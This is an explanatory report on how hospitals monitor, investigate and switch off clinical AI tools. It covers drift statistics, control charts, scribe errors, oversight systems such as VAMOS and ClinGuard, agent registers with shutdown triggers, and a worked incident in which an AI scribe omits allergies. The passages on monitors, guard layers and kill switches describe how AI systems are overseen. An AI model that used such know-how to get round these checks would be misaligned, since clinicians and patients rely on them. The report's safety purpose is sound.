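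*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends that the plan also record baseline performance and the criteria for returning to an older version or retiring the tool. Setting thresholds in advance matters because people who set them after a month of poor performance may be tempted to choose ones that the month's results would have met.

The named person also needs help from colleagues. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some organisations assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional, which adds a data scientist to the two owners that Joyce and colleagues recommend. The IHI also warns that most health systems lack the staff or money to monitor their tools comprehensively.

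Thresholds from the literature can serve as a starting point, but they need testing on local data. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests an alert when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.25, or when accuracy differs by more than 10% between groups of patients. The PSI measures how far the mix of patients has shifted. For each category, the hospital subtracts the old share from the new share and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old share. The PSI is the sum of these products.

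Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients are under 40, 50% are between 40 and 70, and 30% are older. If the shares change to 40%, 40% and 20%, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.14 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.20. The hospital would get no alert, even though the proportion of young patients has doubled. Whether that matters depends on how well the tool works for young patients, which the index does not measure.

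### Early signals and late ones

Some measures are available within hours, while others have to wait until doctors know what was wrong with the patient.

| What the hospital measures | When it is available | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or malformed input | Same day | A broken data feed or a renamed test | The tool may hardly use that item |
| Shift in the inputs | Days | A new scanner or a different mix of patients | The tool may cope well with the change |
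| Shift in the outputs, such as twice as many alerts | Days | A changed setting or software version | Patients may really be sicker |
| Overrides and response times | Days | Alerts that staff find useless | Staff may dismiss correct alerts and accept wrong ones |
| Accuracy against the true diagnosis | Days to years | Whether the tool was right | Treatment may have changed the outcome |
| Effect on patients' health | Months or years | Whether the tool is worth having | Many other things affect health |

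Input data are available early, which Feng and colleagues regard as a major advantage when the outcome is slow or hard to measure. A radiologist's report can confirm or refute a suspected bleed the same day, but a tool that predicts a second cancer may need years of follow-up. Outputs are also available early. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study with chest X-ray tools, tracked them for unusual rises and falls in positive findings.

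But early signals cannot detect every kind of drift. Feng and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical tool that warns of acute low blood pressure. If the hospital adopts new guidelines for managing low blood pressure, the link between a patient's medication history and later blood pressure may change. The predictions can then become less accurate while the inputs look much the same, and staff can detect this only from outcomes. Feng and colleagues therefore advise monitoring staff to subscribe to hospital mailing lists, because it is easier to prepare for an announced policy change than to discover one in the data.

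They also warn against overinterpreting explainability measures, which estimate how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. A rise in the measured importance of heart rate may only mean that more patients now have the heart rates the model weights most heavily. Heart rate could meanwhile have become a worse predictor of who will deteriorate.

Guidance from Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, recommends combining early and late checks. The technical measures include checking the quality of inputs and testing each new version on a fixed set of cases. The clinical measures include error reports from staff, periodic tests against clinical data and a record of discrepancies between predictions and outcomes. Because the cases in the fixed set stay the same, any difference between two versions' results must come from the software. The set needs occasional updates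 so that it still resembles the hospital's current patients.

### Control charts and false alarms

Every measure varies from week to week, even when nothing is wrong. Feng and colleagues borrow two terms from industrial quality control. Common-cause variation is this predictable fluctuation, and special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change in the system. A control chart helps separate them by plotting a measure over time against two limits that mark its normal range. A point outside the limits suggests a special cause.

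For example, suppose the figures given earlier for the invented hospital's sepsis alert, which covered 1,000 inpatients, describe one week. The tool normally produces about 200 alerts a week, with a PPV of 20%. If the weekly PPV varied only by chance, its standard deviation would be the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 200, or about 2.8 percentage points. Hospitals commonly set the limits three standard deviations either side of the average, which here gives roughly 11.5% and 28.5%.

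When planned surgery brings in healthier patients, the PPV falls to 11%. That is so close to the lower limit that the chart would raise an alarm in about half of all weeks, and the hospital would wait about two weeks on average for the first one. In a hospital a quarter of the size, with 46 alerts a week after the change, the limits would be about 2% and 38%, and the same fall in PPV would cause an alarm in only about one week in thirty. Small hospitals therefore have a good reason to pool their figures with others.

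A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can find such a change sooner because it adds up deviations over several weeks. In the small hospital, 11% is about 1.5 standard deviations below the usual 20%. If the chart subtracts 0.5 each week as an allowance for chance, the total grows by about one a week and reaches a limit of five after about five weeks. Its false alarm rate is similar to the ordinary chart's. But a CUSUM chart is harder to explain to a busy clinical owner, and Feng and colleagues advise hospitals to get statistical help when choosing a method.

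False alarms become a serious burden when a hospital has many tools. Suppose it has 40 and each week calculates five measures for each tool in each of ten patient groups, which makes 40 × 5 × 10 = 2,000 checks a week. With normally distributed data and limits at three standard deviations, 0.27% of checks fall outside the limits by chance, giving 2,000 × 0.0027 = 5.4 false alarms a week. If each takes four hours to investigate, they take up more than half of one person's working week. If the hospital has one real fault a month, only about one alarm in 24 is genuine, which is a lower PPV than that of the sepsis alert.

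In practice, the alarms would be less regular. One bad batch of data can set off alarms for several groups at once, and the 0.27% figure is only approximate for small groups. The table compares three ways to reduce the burden.

| Monitoring rule | Checks a week | False alarms a week | Cost in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything every week | 2,000 | 5.4 | None, if staff can keep up |
| Use two measures for each tool instead of five | 800 | 2.2 | A fault that affects only the dropped measures may go unnoticed until a user complains |
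| Check the ten riskiest tools weekly and the other 30 every four weeks | 875 on average | 2.4 | A fault in a less risky tool can wait up to three weeks longer |
| Send an alert only after two weeks in a row outside the limits | 2,000 | About 0.01 | At least one more week, and often several |

Repeat confirmation looks like the best option because it leaves less than one false alarm a year if the weeks are independent, but it delays detection of moderate faults by more than one week. In the larger hospital, where the reduced PPV crosses the limit in half of all weeks, the average wait for two such weeks in a row is six weeks instead of two. A hospital could reasonably require confirmation for a small fall in PPV and act at once if the lactate results disappear.

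Ranking by risk seems the safest of the three rules to begin with, because the longer delays apply to tools that can do less harm. But it depends on someone ranking the tools correctly. As a more technical remedy, Dolin and colleagues argue for separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for declining performance, using methods that need few confirmed diagnoses. Their article is a position paper, and a hospital would still have to decide how many false alarms it can handle.

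### When successful treatment makes a tool look wrong

Outcomes can be a misleading test of a prediction when clinicians act on it, because treatment prompted by an alert can prevent the event that would have confirmed the alert. Feng and colleagues name this problem, treatment-related censoring, as a particular difficulty in monitoring clinical AI.

Suppose a tool warns that 100 patients will develop low blood pressure, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the 60 episodes. The tool also misses 20 patients who develop low blood pressure.

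| | If nobody acted on the alerts | As recorded after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by low blood pressure | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| PPV | 60% | 20% |
| Episodes that the tool had predicted | 60 of 80 | 20 of 40 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 50% |

The tool looks poor in its records, although it has spared 40 patients an episode of low blood pressure. The records can also mislead if tired staff begin to ignore the alerts, because more of the predicted episodes will then occur and the recorded positive predictive value (PPV) will rise as care gets worse.

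Retraining the model on these records could do harm because the new model might learn that patients with the warning signs are usually safe. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of work on algorithmovigilance, cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which monitoring that accounted for this feedback could avoid harmful retraining decisions.

A tool can also stop the hospital from learning the outcome. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a model in Amsterdam that predicts the results of blood cultures, so that emergency doctors can avoid unnecessary ones. If a doctor skips a culture because the model predicts a negative result, nobody finds out whether the model was right. The remaining cultures come disproportionately from patients whom the doctor was worried about or the model rated as more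 likely to test positive.

A hospital can partly account for the effect of treatment on an alert tool's measured accuracy by logging the treatment that followed each alert. Clinicians can then review a sample of charts and judge whether the patients were deteriorating before treatment began. Comparing treated patients with those whose alerts staff dismissed is easier but less reliable, since good clinicians dismiss alerts for patients who look well. Silent evaluation, in which the tool runs without showing staff its output, gives more reliable figures because the output cannot influence treatment. However, it is hard to justify once staff have good reason to believe that the alerts protect patients.

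### VAMOS at Vanderbilt

Vanderbilt University Medical Center has built the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System (VAMOS) to bring this work together for all its tools. Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025) describe its design process in *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*. They held nine sessions in which clinicians, leaders and technical experts helped to create early prototypes. After building a working version, they interviewed eight people about it and revised the design. Reviewers from several disciplines then checked the interface for faults against general usability principles, a method called heuristic evaluation.

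Because users needed different amounts of detail, the design has a dashboard of many models' performance, expandable summaries, and a separate page for each model. An executive can see which tools have a problem, and a data scientist can open a tool's page to look for the cause. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, the platform covers process, outcomes and fairness as well as performance, and lets users consult colleagues.

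Salwei and colleagues found it challenging to support teams spread across the health system. The nurse manager who sees alerts piling up, the engineer who can find the broken data feed and the executive who can pause the tool may work in different buildings and never meet. A dashboard gives them the same information but does not ensure that any of them responds.

Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reports that by April 2026, Embi was describing the platform as "clearly at a 1.0 version". Its full name had become the Vigilant AI Monitoring Operations System, and the team had made it open source so that other health systems could adopt it. Embi demonstrated the dashboard using Vanderbilt's model for predicting readmissions, which staff call Cornelius. Users can set limits for measures such as accuracy, drift, fairness and how staff respond to alerts.

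The published evaluation assesses the design but does not measure whether Vanderbilt now finds failing tools sooner. Embi's team is also running randomised trials of AI tools, including one that aims to prevent blood clots in hospital patients. Such a trial avoids the problem of treated patients by comparing people whose clinicians have the tool with people whose clinicians do not, so a clot that the tool helped to prevent counts in its favour.

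### Checking each scan with five more models

Radiology tools present a different difficulty because most are commercial products whose inner workings the hospital cannot inspect. In a Stanford University policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) propose checking such a tool against five other models that look for bleeding on the same head CT. If all five agree with the commercial tool, the radiologist can have more confidence in its answer. If most disagree with a positive finding, the radiologist should take a closer look. The method doesn't require a true diagnosis for each new scan, so it can warn the radiologist while they are still reading the images.

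The numbers come from *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that preceded the brief. It tested the method on 2,919 head CTs with an FDA-cleared tool.

| | All five models agreed with the tool | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The tool was right | 1,479 scans | 848 scans |
| The tool was wrong | 138 scans | 454 scans |

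Fang and colleagues point out that the five models and the tool were all wrong in only about 4% of scans. But those scans accounted for 23% of the tool's 592 errors. They mostly showed very small bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed, which are also hard for radiologists. A radiologist who checks less carefully when all six models agree could therefore miss some of the cases that most need attention.

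The share of false alarms depends on how common bleeds are. The next table shows that share at three rates of bleeding, which are close to those among Stanford's emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients. It also shows the relative improvement in accuracy if radiologists corrected the errors that the method flagged.

| Share of patients with a bleed | Tool reports a bleed: accuracy gain / false alarms | Tool reports no bleed: accuracy gain / false alarms |
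|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% / 0.89% | 3.4% / 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% / 0.45% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% / 0.14% | 0.41% / 1.4% |

Warnings about positive findings were worthwhile in all three settings, but among outpatients, warnings about negative findings produced more false alarms than improvement. A hospital might switch those off for outpatients, although the comparison gives a missed bleed the same weight as an unnecessary second look, and the missed bleed is usually far worse. The gains are also only potential, because the calculation assumes that radiologists would correct the flagged errors, and people do not always respond to warnings as intended.

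Training the five models takes thousands of labelled scans and must be repeated for each new use. The brief also reports differences in performance by sex, age and race. The preprint suggests charting the level of agreement over time to detect drift, which would suit hospitals that wait a long time for confirmed diagnoses. But if a new scanner caused all six models to make the same errors, agreement would stay high while accuracy fell. The hospital would still need to compare a sample of results with radiologists' final reports.

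### Tools that write text

Unlike a sepsis alert, which is either right or wrong, a drafted note can be mostly right but omit an allergy and put the patient's symptoms in the wrong order. Monitoring therefore has to establish how serious each error is. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 1.47% of generated content was hallucinated and nearly half of those hallucinations were clinically major.

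Measuring errors this rare requires large samples. If a clinician reads 100 notes and finds no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, using the standard 95% confidence limit. To lower that limit to 1%, the hospital would need about 300 notes without a serious error, which is 25 hours' work at five minutes a note. A hospital that wants a separate figure for each specialty or language would need several times as many notes.

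Logs provide signals that take less effort to collect, such as how much clinicians change a draft before signing it. Heavy editing suggests a poor draft. Light editing is harder to interpret, because it may mean the draft was good or the clinician hardly read it. *IMPACC Monitoring*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes how the university piloted a process for choosing measures by applying it to its AI scribe. The university began with measures from published studies and looked for a small, feasible set that covered immediate priorities such as safety, equity and the effect on staff's work.

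One language model may also perform dozens of tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes monitoring the capabilities that tasks share rather than each task separately. If a model summarises discharge letters, referrals and clinic visits, a decline in its summaries could affect all three, and one set of tests might detect it. High-risk uses would still need their own checks and human review. The paper also suggests studying whether another language model could judge the outputs, because human reviewers miss errors when they rely too much on the software. An AI judge could share the blind spots of the model it checks, as the five models at Stanford sometimes did, so clinicians would have to check the judge too.

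### Agents that act in the patient record

Helsedirektoratet advises more extensive monitoring for systems with more autonomy. An agent can act before anyone has read its output, so a hospital needs a log of each action, the information the agent used and whether the action had the intended result. The result needs to be logged because a record that an agent sent a referral does not prove that the specialist's office received it.

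Shah and colleagues have studied Hyperscribe, an agent in live use that listens to a consultation and turns it into structured changes to the patient's record, such as a new diagnosis or a medication order. The American company Canvas Medical developed both the agent and the record system it works in. Hyperscribe first transcribes the conversation, then identifies instructions, fills in the details and prepares the changes. When audit logging is on, the system records the language model's inputs and outputs at each stage, so engineers can find where an error began.

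The study combined four channels of monitoring:

- **Scoring against rubrics.** Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 sets of criteria for what a good note should contain in 823 cases, of which 736 were real and 87 synthetic. The team used them to test seven versions of the agent.
- **Feedback from users.** Clinicians submitted 107 comments between September and December 2025.
- **Technical performance.** The median processing time was 8.1 seconds for each segment of audio. In the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note met an error, but automatic retries raised the completion rate to 99.6%.
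- **Cost.** Computing for the tests cost about $25,000, and clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics.

The median score rose from 84% to 95%. Nearly all of the improvement came when the team switched to newer versions of the underlying language models. Four earlier versions of the agent, including three with changes to its instructions and structure, had all scored between 83% and 84%. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that better models probably contributed more than their own engineering. For a hospital, a vendor's change of model can therefore affect quality more than any other change in the release notes, and could presumably lower it as easily as raise it.

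Users reported problems that the scores would have missed or hidden in an average. In one case, the agent recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team rewrote the instructions for telling speakers apart and changed the transcription service, after which such complaints fell to two. Error reports declined from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. These percentages come from the few comments that early adopters chose to submit, and users also report fewer errors when they stop checking the record closely.

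The averages can hide serious events too. In the final version, a quarter of the scores were 80% or lower. The categories for investigating complaints include complex technical problems, and the example given is one patient's data contaminating another patient's record, with the cause unclear. One such event could matter more than dozens of complaints about long-winded notes. The 99.6% completion rate measures only whether the software finished, and a completed note can be wrong.

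Clinicians found treatment plans especially hard to turn into scoring criteria, although these parts of a note most directly affect what happens next. The study covers one agent in one record system, and four of its nine authors, including the first, work for Canvas Medical. It shows that a vendor can monitor an agent through several channels at once. A hospital without access to the vendor's logs could collect its own users' complaints but would struggle to find their causes.

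Checking an AI agent's actions before it carries them out would catch some errors earlier. In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) propose a separate software layer that compares each proposed action with the patient's data and the hospital's rules, then approves it, sends it back for revision, blocks it or passes it to a person. The software records every decision. If staff override the checks too often, the hospital tests new thresholds in the background and has clinicians review them before use.

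Wu and colleagues tried ClinGuard, a proof of concept, on past patient records. A pilot at Duke is still only a proposal. Fixed rules are a sensible way to stop an agent from sending a referral without the required documents. They are less useful against a plausible but wrong diagnosis that breaks no rule, so the hospital would still have to monitor outcomes.

Hospitals may also lose track of the agents themselves. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) proposes a register that gives each agent an owner and limited permissions, a log of every software tool it uses, and automatic triggers for shutting it down. In the paper's simulation, this arrangement reduced incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance. The hospitals were synthetic, and Prakash and colleagues assumed the probabilities of failure and detection, so the percentages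 are not evidence from patient care. The simulation is more useful as a warning about staffing, because about 80% of the simulated benefit disappeared when hospitals stopped halfway through introducing the controls.

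## How a hospital investigates and stops a failing tool

Monitoring can show that a tool has changed, but someone has to find out why and decide whether to keep it running. Many faults never appear on a dashboard and are found because a staff member notices one odd case.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI scribe in its clinics and emergency department. On a Monday night the vendor installs an update, and from Tuesday the scribe's draft notes often leave out allergies that patients mention. On Thursday evening a new patient tells an emergency doctor that penicillin makes her throat swell. The draft omits this, and the doctor signs it and goes home. A colleague, relying only on the note, prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. At 9 p.m. a pharmacist asks the patient about allergies, withholds the drug and files a safety report. The patient is unharmed, so this is a near miss.

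A scribe tested on simulated medication histories made a similar mistake, recording a prawn allergy as "nil known", according to *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*. It was one of only 46 errors in 2,160 recorded items, but a missed allergy can be serious even when the overall error rate is low.

### Why events like this go unreported

A pharmacist who notices that a doctor prescribed the wrong antibiotic probably doesn't know that software drafted the note, so she files a medication error on a form that has no question about AI. The patient is unlikely to connect the error to the software either. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients and relatives are often the first to detect harm but rarely see the AI tools a hospital uses. Staff may not know which AI tools are part of their own work.

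The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, shares a safety reporting system with the Department of Defense that receives about 180,000 submissions a year. For VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the department's inspectors searched the system for any mention of AI and found none, although staff were using two general-purpose chat tools for clinical work.

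The VA had no measure of how widely staff used these tools in patient care. Light use may explain part of that result but is unlikely to explain all of it, because staff had shared 135 prompts through an internal app, and the inspectors classed 79 of them as clinical, including 56 for writing notes. The AI lead at the VA's patient safety centre told the inspectors that a safety manager may categorise an event by what happened to the patient and never record that AI played a part. The centre had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the system's list of causes, but got no formal decision. After the inspectors raised the problem, the VA planned to add an AI category and train staff by April 2027.

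Even a better form can only capture errors that somebody notices. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) studied scribe errors at MedStar Health, an American health system. They turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, which researchers and junior doctors read aloud to two commercial scribes. The 44 drafts contained 127 errors, an average of 2.9 each, although 13 drafts had none. Of the errors, 88 were omissions.

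Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors to spot because the clinician has to remember what the patient said, perhaps after several more appointments. A false statement, by contrast, is visible in the note. Their sample was small, the visits were re-enacted, and they did not rate how serious each error was. Omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of the other's, so a hospital needs figures for its own scribe. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* had doctors audit their own notes, which is likely to undercount omissions because it also relies on their memory of the visit.

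Another MedStar simulation tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained a significant error. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. One draft misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and five of the 20 physicians noticed. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

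In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar's human factors research centre, says that 75% of physicians miss the error in such a draft. His figure matches the result for the child with ketoacidosis. The exact rate is uncertain with only 20 physicians, but the emergency doctor who signed the faulty note made a common mistake, and other doctors in the hospital have probably made it since Tuesday.

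### AI flags and feedback buttons

Joyce and colleagues recommend adding an AI flag, like the one at Duke Health, to ordinary safety reports. Some health systems already require a specialist to review any report that might involve clinical AI. At Duke, an AI clinical reviewer and a monitor from the oversight programme join the review of a flagged event, and the reviewer records the severity, the root cause and the steps taken. In March 2026 Duke's Nicoleta Economou said Duke was still introducing the flag, and neither she nor the paper gives a count of flagged events.

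MedStar's reporting system also lets staff indicate that AI may have been involved. Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" because staff often blame something else. MedStar is working towards regular tests of each tool, similar to the Leapfrog test that hospitals use for decision support in their record systems.

His objection applies to the pharmacist, who would have had no reason to tick the box. A hospital could avoid depending on her knowledge by labelling every AI-drafted note in the record. The reporting system could then add the flag automatically when someone reports an event involving a labelled note.

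Joyce and colleagues also suggest putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a tool's output, for results that seem wrong or strange. The buttons take a second to press and can pick up concerns too minor for a safety report. Duke has a separate inbox for such concerns. But a button in the scribe's window would not have helped here, because the doctor who saw that window had not noticed the omission and the pharmacist never opened the scribe.

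### Triage and evidence

In the invented hospital, the note has a label, so the report goes to an on-call doctor who specialises in clinical software and knows the scribe. She listens to the recording and hears the patient mention penicillin. The allergy is in the transcript but not in the draft, so the emergency doctor did not delete it. She finds Monday's update in the release log.

By 9.45 p.m. she has good reason to suspect the scribe software, which is still drafting notes in the emergency department. A suspected software error is more urgent than a similar slip by a tired doctor because, as Economou warns, an AI tool can repeat an error across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognises the pattern.

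Next, she preserves the evidence. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) advises investigators to keep the user's role, the clinical context and what the interface showed, along with the usual logs of inputs, outputs and versions. For the scribe, that means the recording, transcript, draft, signed note and the settings used that evening. If the vendor deletes recordings after seven days, Tuesday's will be deleted the following Tuesday, so she asks the vendor at once to suspend deletion.

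An investigator can't count on recreating the fault later, because a language model may produce a different draft from the same conversation and the vendor may have changed the software again by then. Mui and colleagues advise investigators to continue even if logs are missing, and to record the gap as a weakness that the hospital must fix.

On Friday morning the technical owner tests whether the update caused the problem. He checks the notes from 20 visits in the week before the update and 20 in the days after it, all with an allergy in the transcript. The old version omitted none of the allergies, and the new one omitted six. A difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 50 times. At five minutes a note, the test takes a little over three hours, so the hospital has to make its first decision without the result.

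### Judging harm and deciding what to do

Duke's dashboards sort safety events into harm, mitigated harm and near misses. The event involving the pharmacist's patient counts as a near miss, but that describes only the outcome. When deciding what to do about the scribe, the hospital also has to consider how bad the next event could be and how many patients are exposed. A severe penicillin reaction can be fatal, and the scribe drafts about 800 notes a day.

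| Decision | What it would mean for the scribe | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Doctors keep using it while the deployment team checks a sample of notes | The fault is isolated or could not plausibly hurt anyone |
| Restrict | The allergy section stays blank, and the doctor must complete it before signing | The fault affects one function or department that the hospital can isolate |
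| Pause | Doctors write their own notes | The fault could cause serious harm and nobody knows its extent |
| Roll back | The vendor restores the version from before Monday | The update caused the fault and the old version is still safe to run |
| Retire | The hospital removes the scribe for good | The vendor cannot fix the fault, or it keeps coming back |

An email telling doctors to read their drafts carefully would be a weak restriction, because the physicians in the MedStar simulation had to review drafts and still missed most of the errors. A blank field that the doctor must fill in is safer because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing that something is missing.

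A rollback can be the quickest fix, but the hospital may not be able to do it alone. If the scribe runs on the vendor's servers, only the vendor can restore the old version. Monday's update may also have closed a security hole that a rollback would reopen.

### Who can switch a tool off at night

Joyce and colleagues want the deployment team's file to include a plan for pausing the tool, as well as the fallback procedure. They don't specify who can pause it at 10 p.m., when the oversight committee may not meet for another two weeks. A hospital could give the on-call doctor and the on-call IT manager standing permission to pause any tool on an agreed list, and require them to tell the tool's owners by morning. Restarting the tool should require more people than pausing it, including someone from the oversight team.

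Permission to switch off the scribe is useful only if the hospital can do so itself. Its own IT staff should be able to remove the scribe from the record system without waiting for the vendor's support desk, and they should rehearse this as they would their response to a cyber attack.

The on-call doctor pauses the scribe at 10 p.m. The decision is easy because wrongly leaving it running could kill a patient. With the clinics closed, an unnecessary pause would only mean some extra typing for a few emergency doctors.

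By 8 a.m. on Friday, keeping the scribe off is harder to justify. If writing a note by hand takes five minutes longer, 800 notes will take an extra 67 hours, or 80 minutes for each of 50 doctors. Clinics will run late, and rushed doctors forget things too. The hospital accepts this for one morning while the technical owner completes his test. At noon the vendor restores the old version, the technical owner checks it on the recordings that the new version got wrong, and the scribe goes back into use.

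Pausing a tool is harder to justify when it helps find sick patients. The sepsis alert in the earlier invented example still flagged 20 of 25 cases after the hospital's patients changed, although only one alert in nine was correct. Suppose nurses would recognise 12 of those 20 cases just as early without the alert. Switching it off would spare the staff 164 false alerts but delay treatment for the other eight patients. The hospital should probably leave it on while it looks for a better threshold.

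Suppose instead that a broken laboratory feed means the alert flags only five of the 25, and nurses assume that the patients it doesn't flag are well. Switching the alert off and returning to scheduled checks would then probably be safer. To decide, the hospital should compare the faulty alert with the care that tonight's staff can give without it. A plan that needs two extra nurses won't work on a ward that doesn't have them, and nurses who joined after the alert was introduced may never have screened patients by hand.

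In *Recommendations to ensure safety of AI in real-world clinical care*, a 2024 commentary in JAMA, Sittig and Singh advised hospitals to develop procedures for turning off a malfunctioning AI system and returning smoothly to manual work, according to Medical Dialogues' *Recommendations for Safe Implementation of AI in Real World Clinical Setting*. Many hospitals were still writing their first AI policies at the time. Sittig and Singh also recommended a dedicated AI governance and safety committee, or AI experts on an existing committee, according to a summary titled *Safety of AI in Real World Clinical Care*.

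Official guidance soon adopted parts of this. The US government's 2025 SAFER Guides, which set out safe practice for electronic health records, call for AI experts on oversight committees and for monitoring with local data. The Joint Commission followed with its own guidance in September 2025.

Practice has been slower to change. VA OIG found in 2026 that the VA had applied formal safeguards, including testing before use and continuing monitoring, to an AI scribe it was piloting, but not to its chat tools, which staff also used to draft notes. VA leaders had compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected that comparison because a chat tool writes new text.

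### Telling the vendor and staff, and finding the patients

The technical owner sends the vendor the version number, the time of the update, an anonymised example and the results of the Friday test. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to agree in advance on a channel for such reports, so that the clinical owner and the vendor can investigate together. The vendor may feel less urgency than the hospital, especially if the contract leaves the hospital liable.

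The message to staff should tell them what to do: "Notes drafted since Tuesday may be missing allergies. Ask the patient again before you prescribe." It should reach pharmacists and ward nurses as well as the doctors who use the scribe. The pharmacist who reported the problem should also hear what her report led to, since people who never get an answer may stop reporting.

Pausing the scribe does not correct notes that already omit a patient's allergy. The scribe drafted about 2,400 notes from Tuesday to Thursday, and reading them all at five minutes each would take 200 hours. Instead, the technical owner runs a program that searches the transcripts for allergies and checks whether each one appears in the signed note.

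| Search of the invented hospital's records | Patients |
|---|---|
| Notes that the scribe drafted after the update, one per patient | 2,400 |
| Patients who mentioned an allergy | 480 |
| Signed notes that omit it | 120 |
| Allergy also missing from the record's separate allergy list | 30 |
| Prescribed a drug to which they are allergic | 3 |

For 90 of the 120 patients, the separate allergy list could still warn a prescriber. Staff telephone the other 30 and correct their records, starting with the three who have a dangerous prescription. One is the pharmacist's patient, whose near miss prompted the investigation. Another has not started the tablets. The third has taken two doses and has a rash, and the hospital would not have found this harm without the investigation.

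The hospital can run this search only if it knows which notes the scribe drafted. The VA could not have run a similar search for its chat tools, because it had no way to identify AI-written records afterwards.

The case can close once the vendor has a corrected version that passes the hospital's tests and staff have contacted every affected patient. Someone also needs to work out why the hospital installed an unchecked update.

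### Morbidity and mortality conferences for AI

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review deaths and complications to learn from them rather than to punish anyone. Mui and colleagues propose a version for clinical AI. It would cover harm and near misses, including events in which AI's role is plausible but uncertain. It would also cover clinicians' use of consumer AI tools unapproved by the hospital, but not patients consulting a chatbot on their own.

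The process has five steps: detecting the event, taking a standard report, preserving evidence, reviewing the event with staff from several professions, and tracking the corrective action. The standard report has 12 fields, including the tool's output and what a safe output would have been. Investigators can add ten more, such as the approved use, the actual use and whether existing monitoring should have caught the fault. Mui and colleagues say that front-line staff should not have to carry out a technical investigation, but one of the 12 fields is for supporting literature. A pharmacist working late is unlikely to look up a guideline, so investigators should probably fill in that field.

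The reviewers then classify the event in four parts. For the scribe, the result might look like this:

- **Trigger:** a patient mentioned an allergy in conversation after the vendor's update.
- **Mechanism:** the new version left the allergy out of the draft, and the doctor did not notice.
- **Clinical pathway:** a second doctor relied on the note and prescribed a dangerous drug.
- **Corrective action:** the technical owner tests each new version on recordings that contain allergies, and the record system asks doctors to confirm allergies before they sign.

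Mui and colleagues want to avoid blaming either the software or the clinician for the whole event. In this case, the scribe dropped the allergy, a doctor signed the note, the vendor released a faulty version and the hospital did not test it. Retraining the doctor would leave the other three problems in place. Every review must end with a corrective action, a person responsible for it, a deadline and a plan to check the result.

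The proposal makes four demands on the hospital's structure:

- The body in charge of reviews must be independent of the people who develop AI or manage the vendors.
- It must report to the hospital's patient safety or quality committee.
- It must have explicit authority to assign and track corrective actions among clinicians, IT staff and vendors.
- The hospital must define when an event goes to its leaders, the vendor, regulators or other outside authorities.

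The third demand may be the hardest to meet. A hospital can order its own IT staff to test updates, but it can make a vendor act only as far as the contract allows. Mui and colleagues recognise that without follow-up, the conferences could describe failures without preventing any. They suggest adapting a hospital's existing review meetings, which in the United States may also make the discussions legally confidential.

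The framework is a proposal with no outcome data. Mui and colleagues tried it on five invented cases, each with a faulty answer from a commercial language model. In one, the model recommended refilling an arthritis patient's prescription for daily methotrexate, which is normally taken once a week for arthritis because daily doses can be fatal. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, four for each case. However, their initials match those of two of the paper's four authors, who could be expected to agree because they know the scheme well. The cases were also simpler than real ones because the form already gave the faulty output, the correct answer and the relevant literature.

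Mui and colleagues call for tests across hospitals, tools and reviewers. They also warn that the conferences would mostly cover events in which someone had already recognised AI's involvement. If the pharmacist's report had gone into the system as an ordinary medication error, it would not have reached a conference.

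## Failures and attacks that only comparison between hospitals reveals

A shared failure is one fault that affects several hospitals because they use the same model, vendor, setting or data source. For example, the vendor that sent a faulty update to the invented hospital's scribe probably sent it to other customers the same night. A nurse at one hospital might spot a missing allergy and add it, while a doctor at another might assume that she herself had deleted a line by mistake. Each hospital has one odd note and little reason to suspect the software, but together they have enough cases to reveal a pattern.

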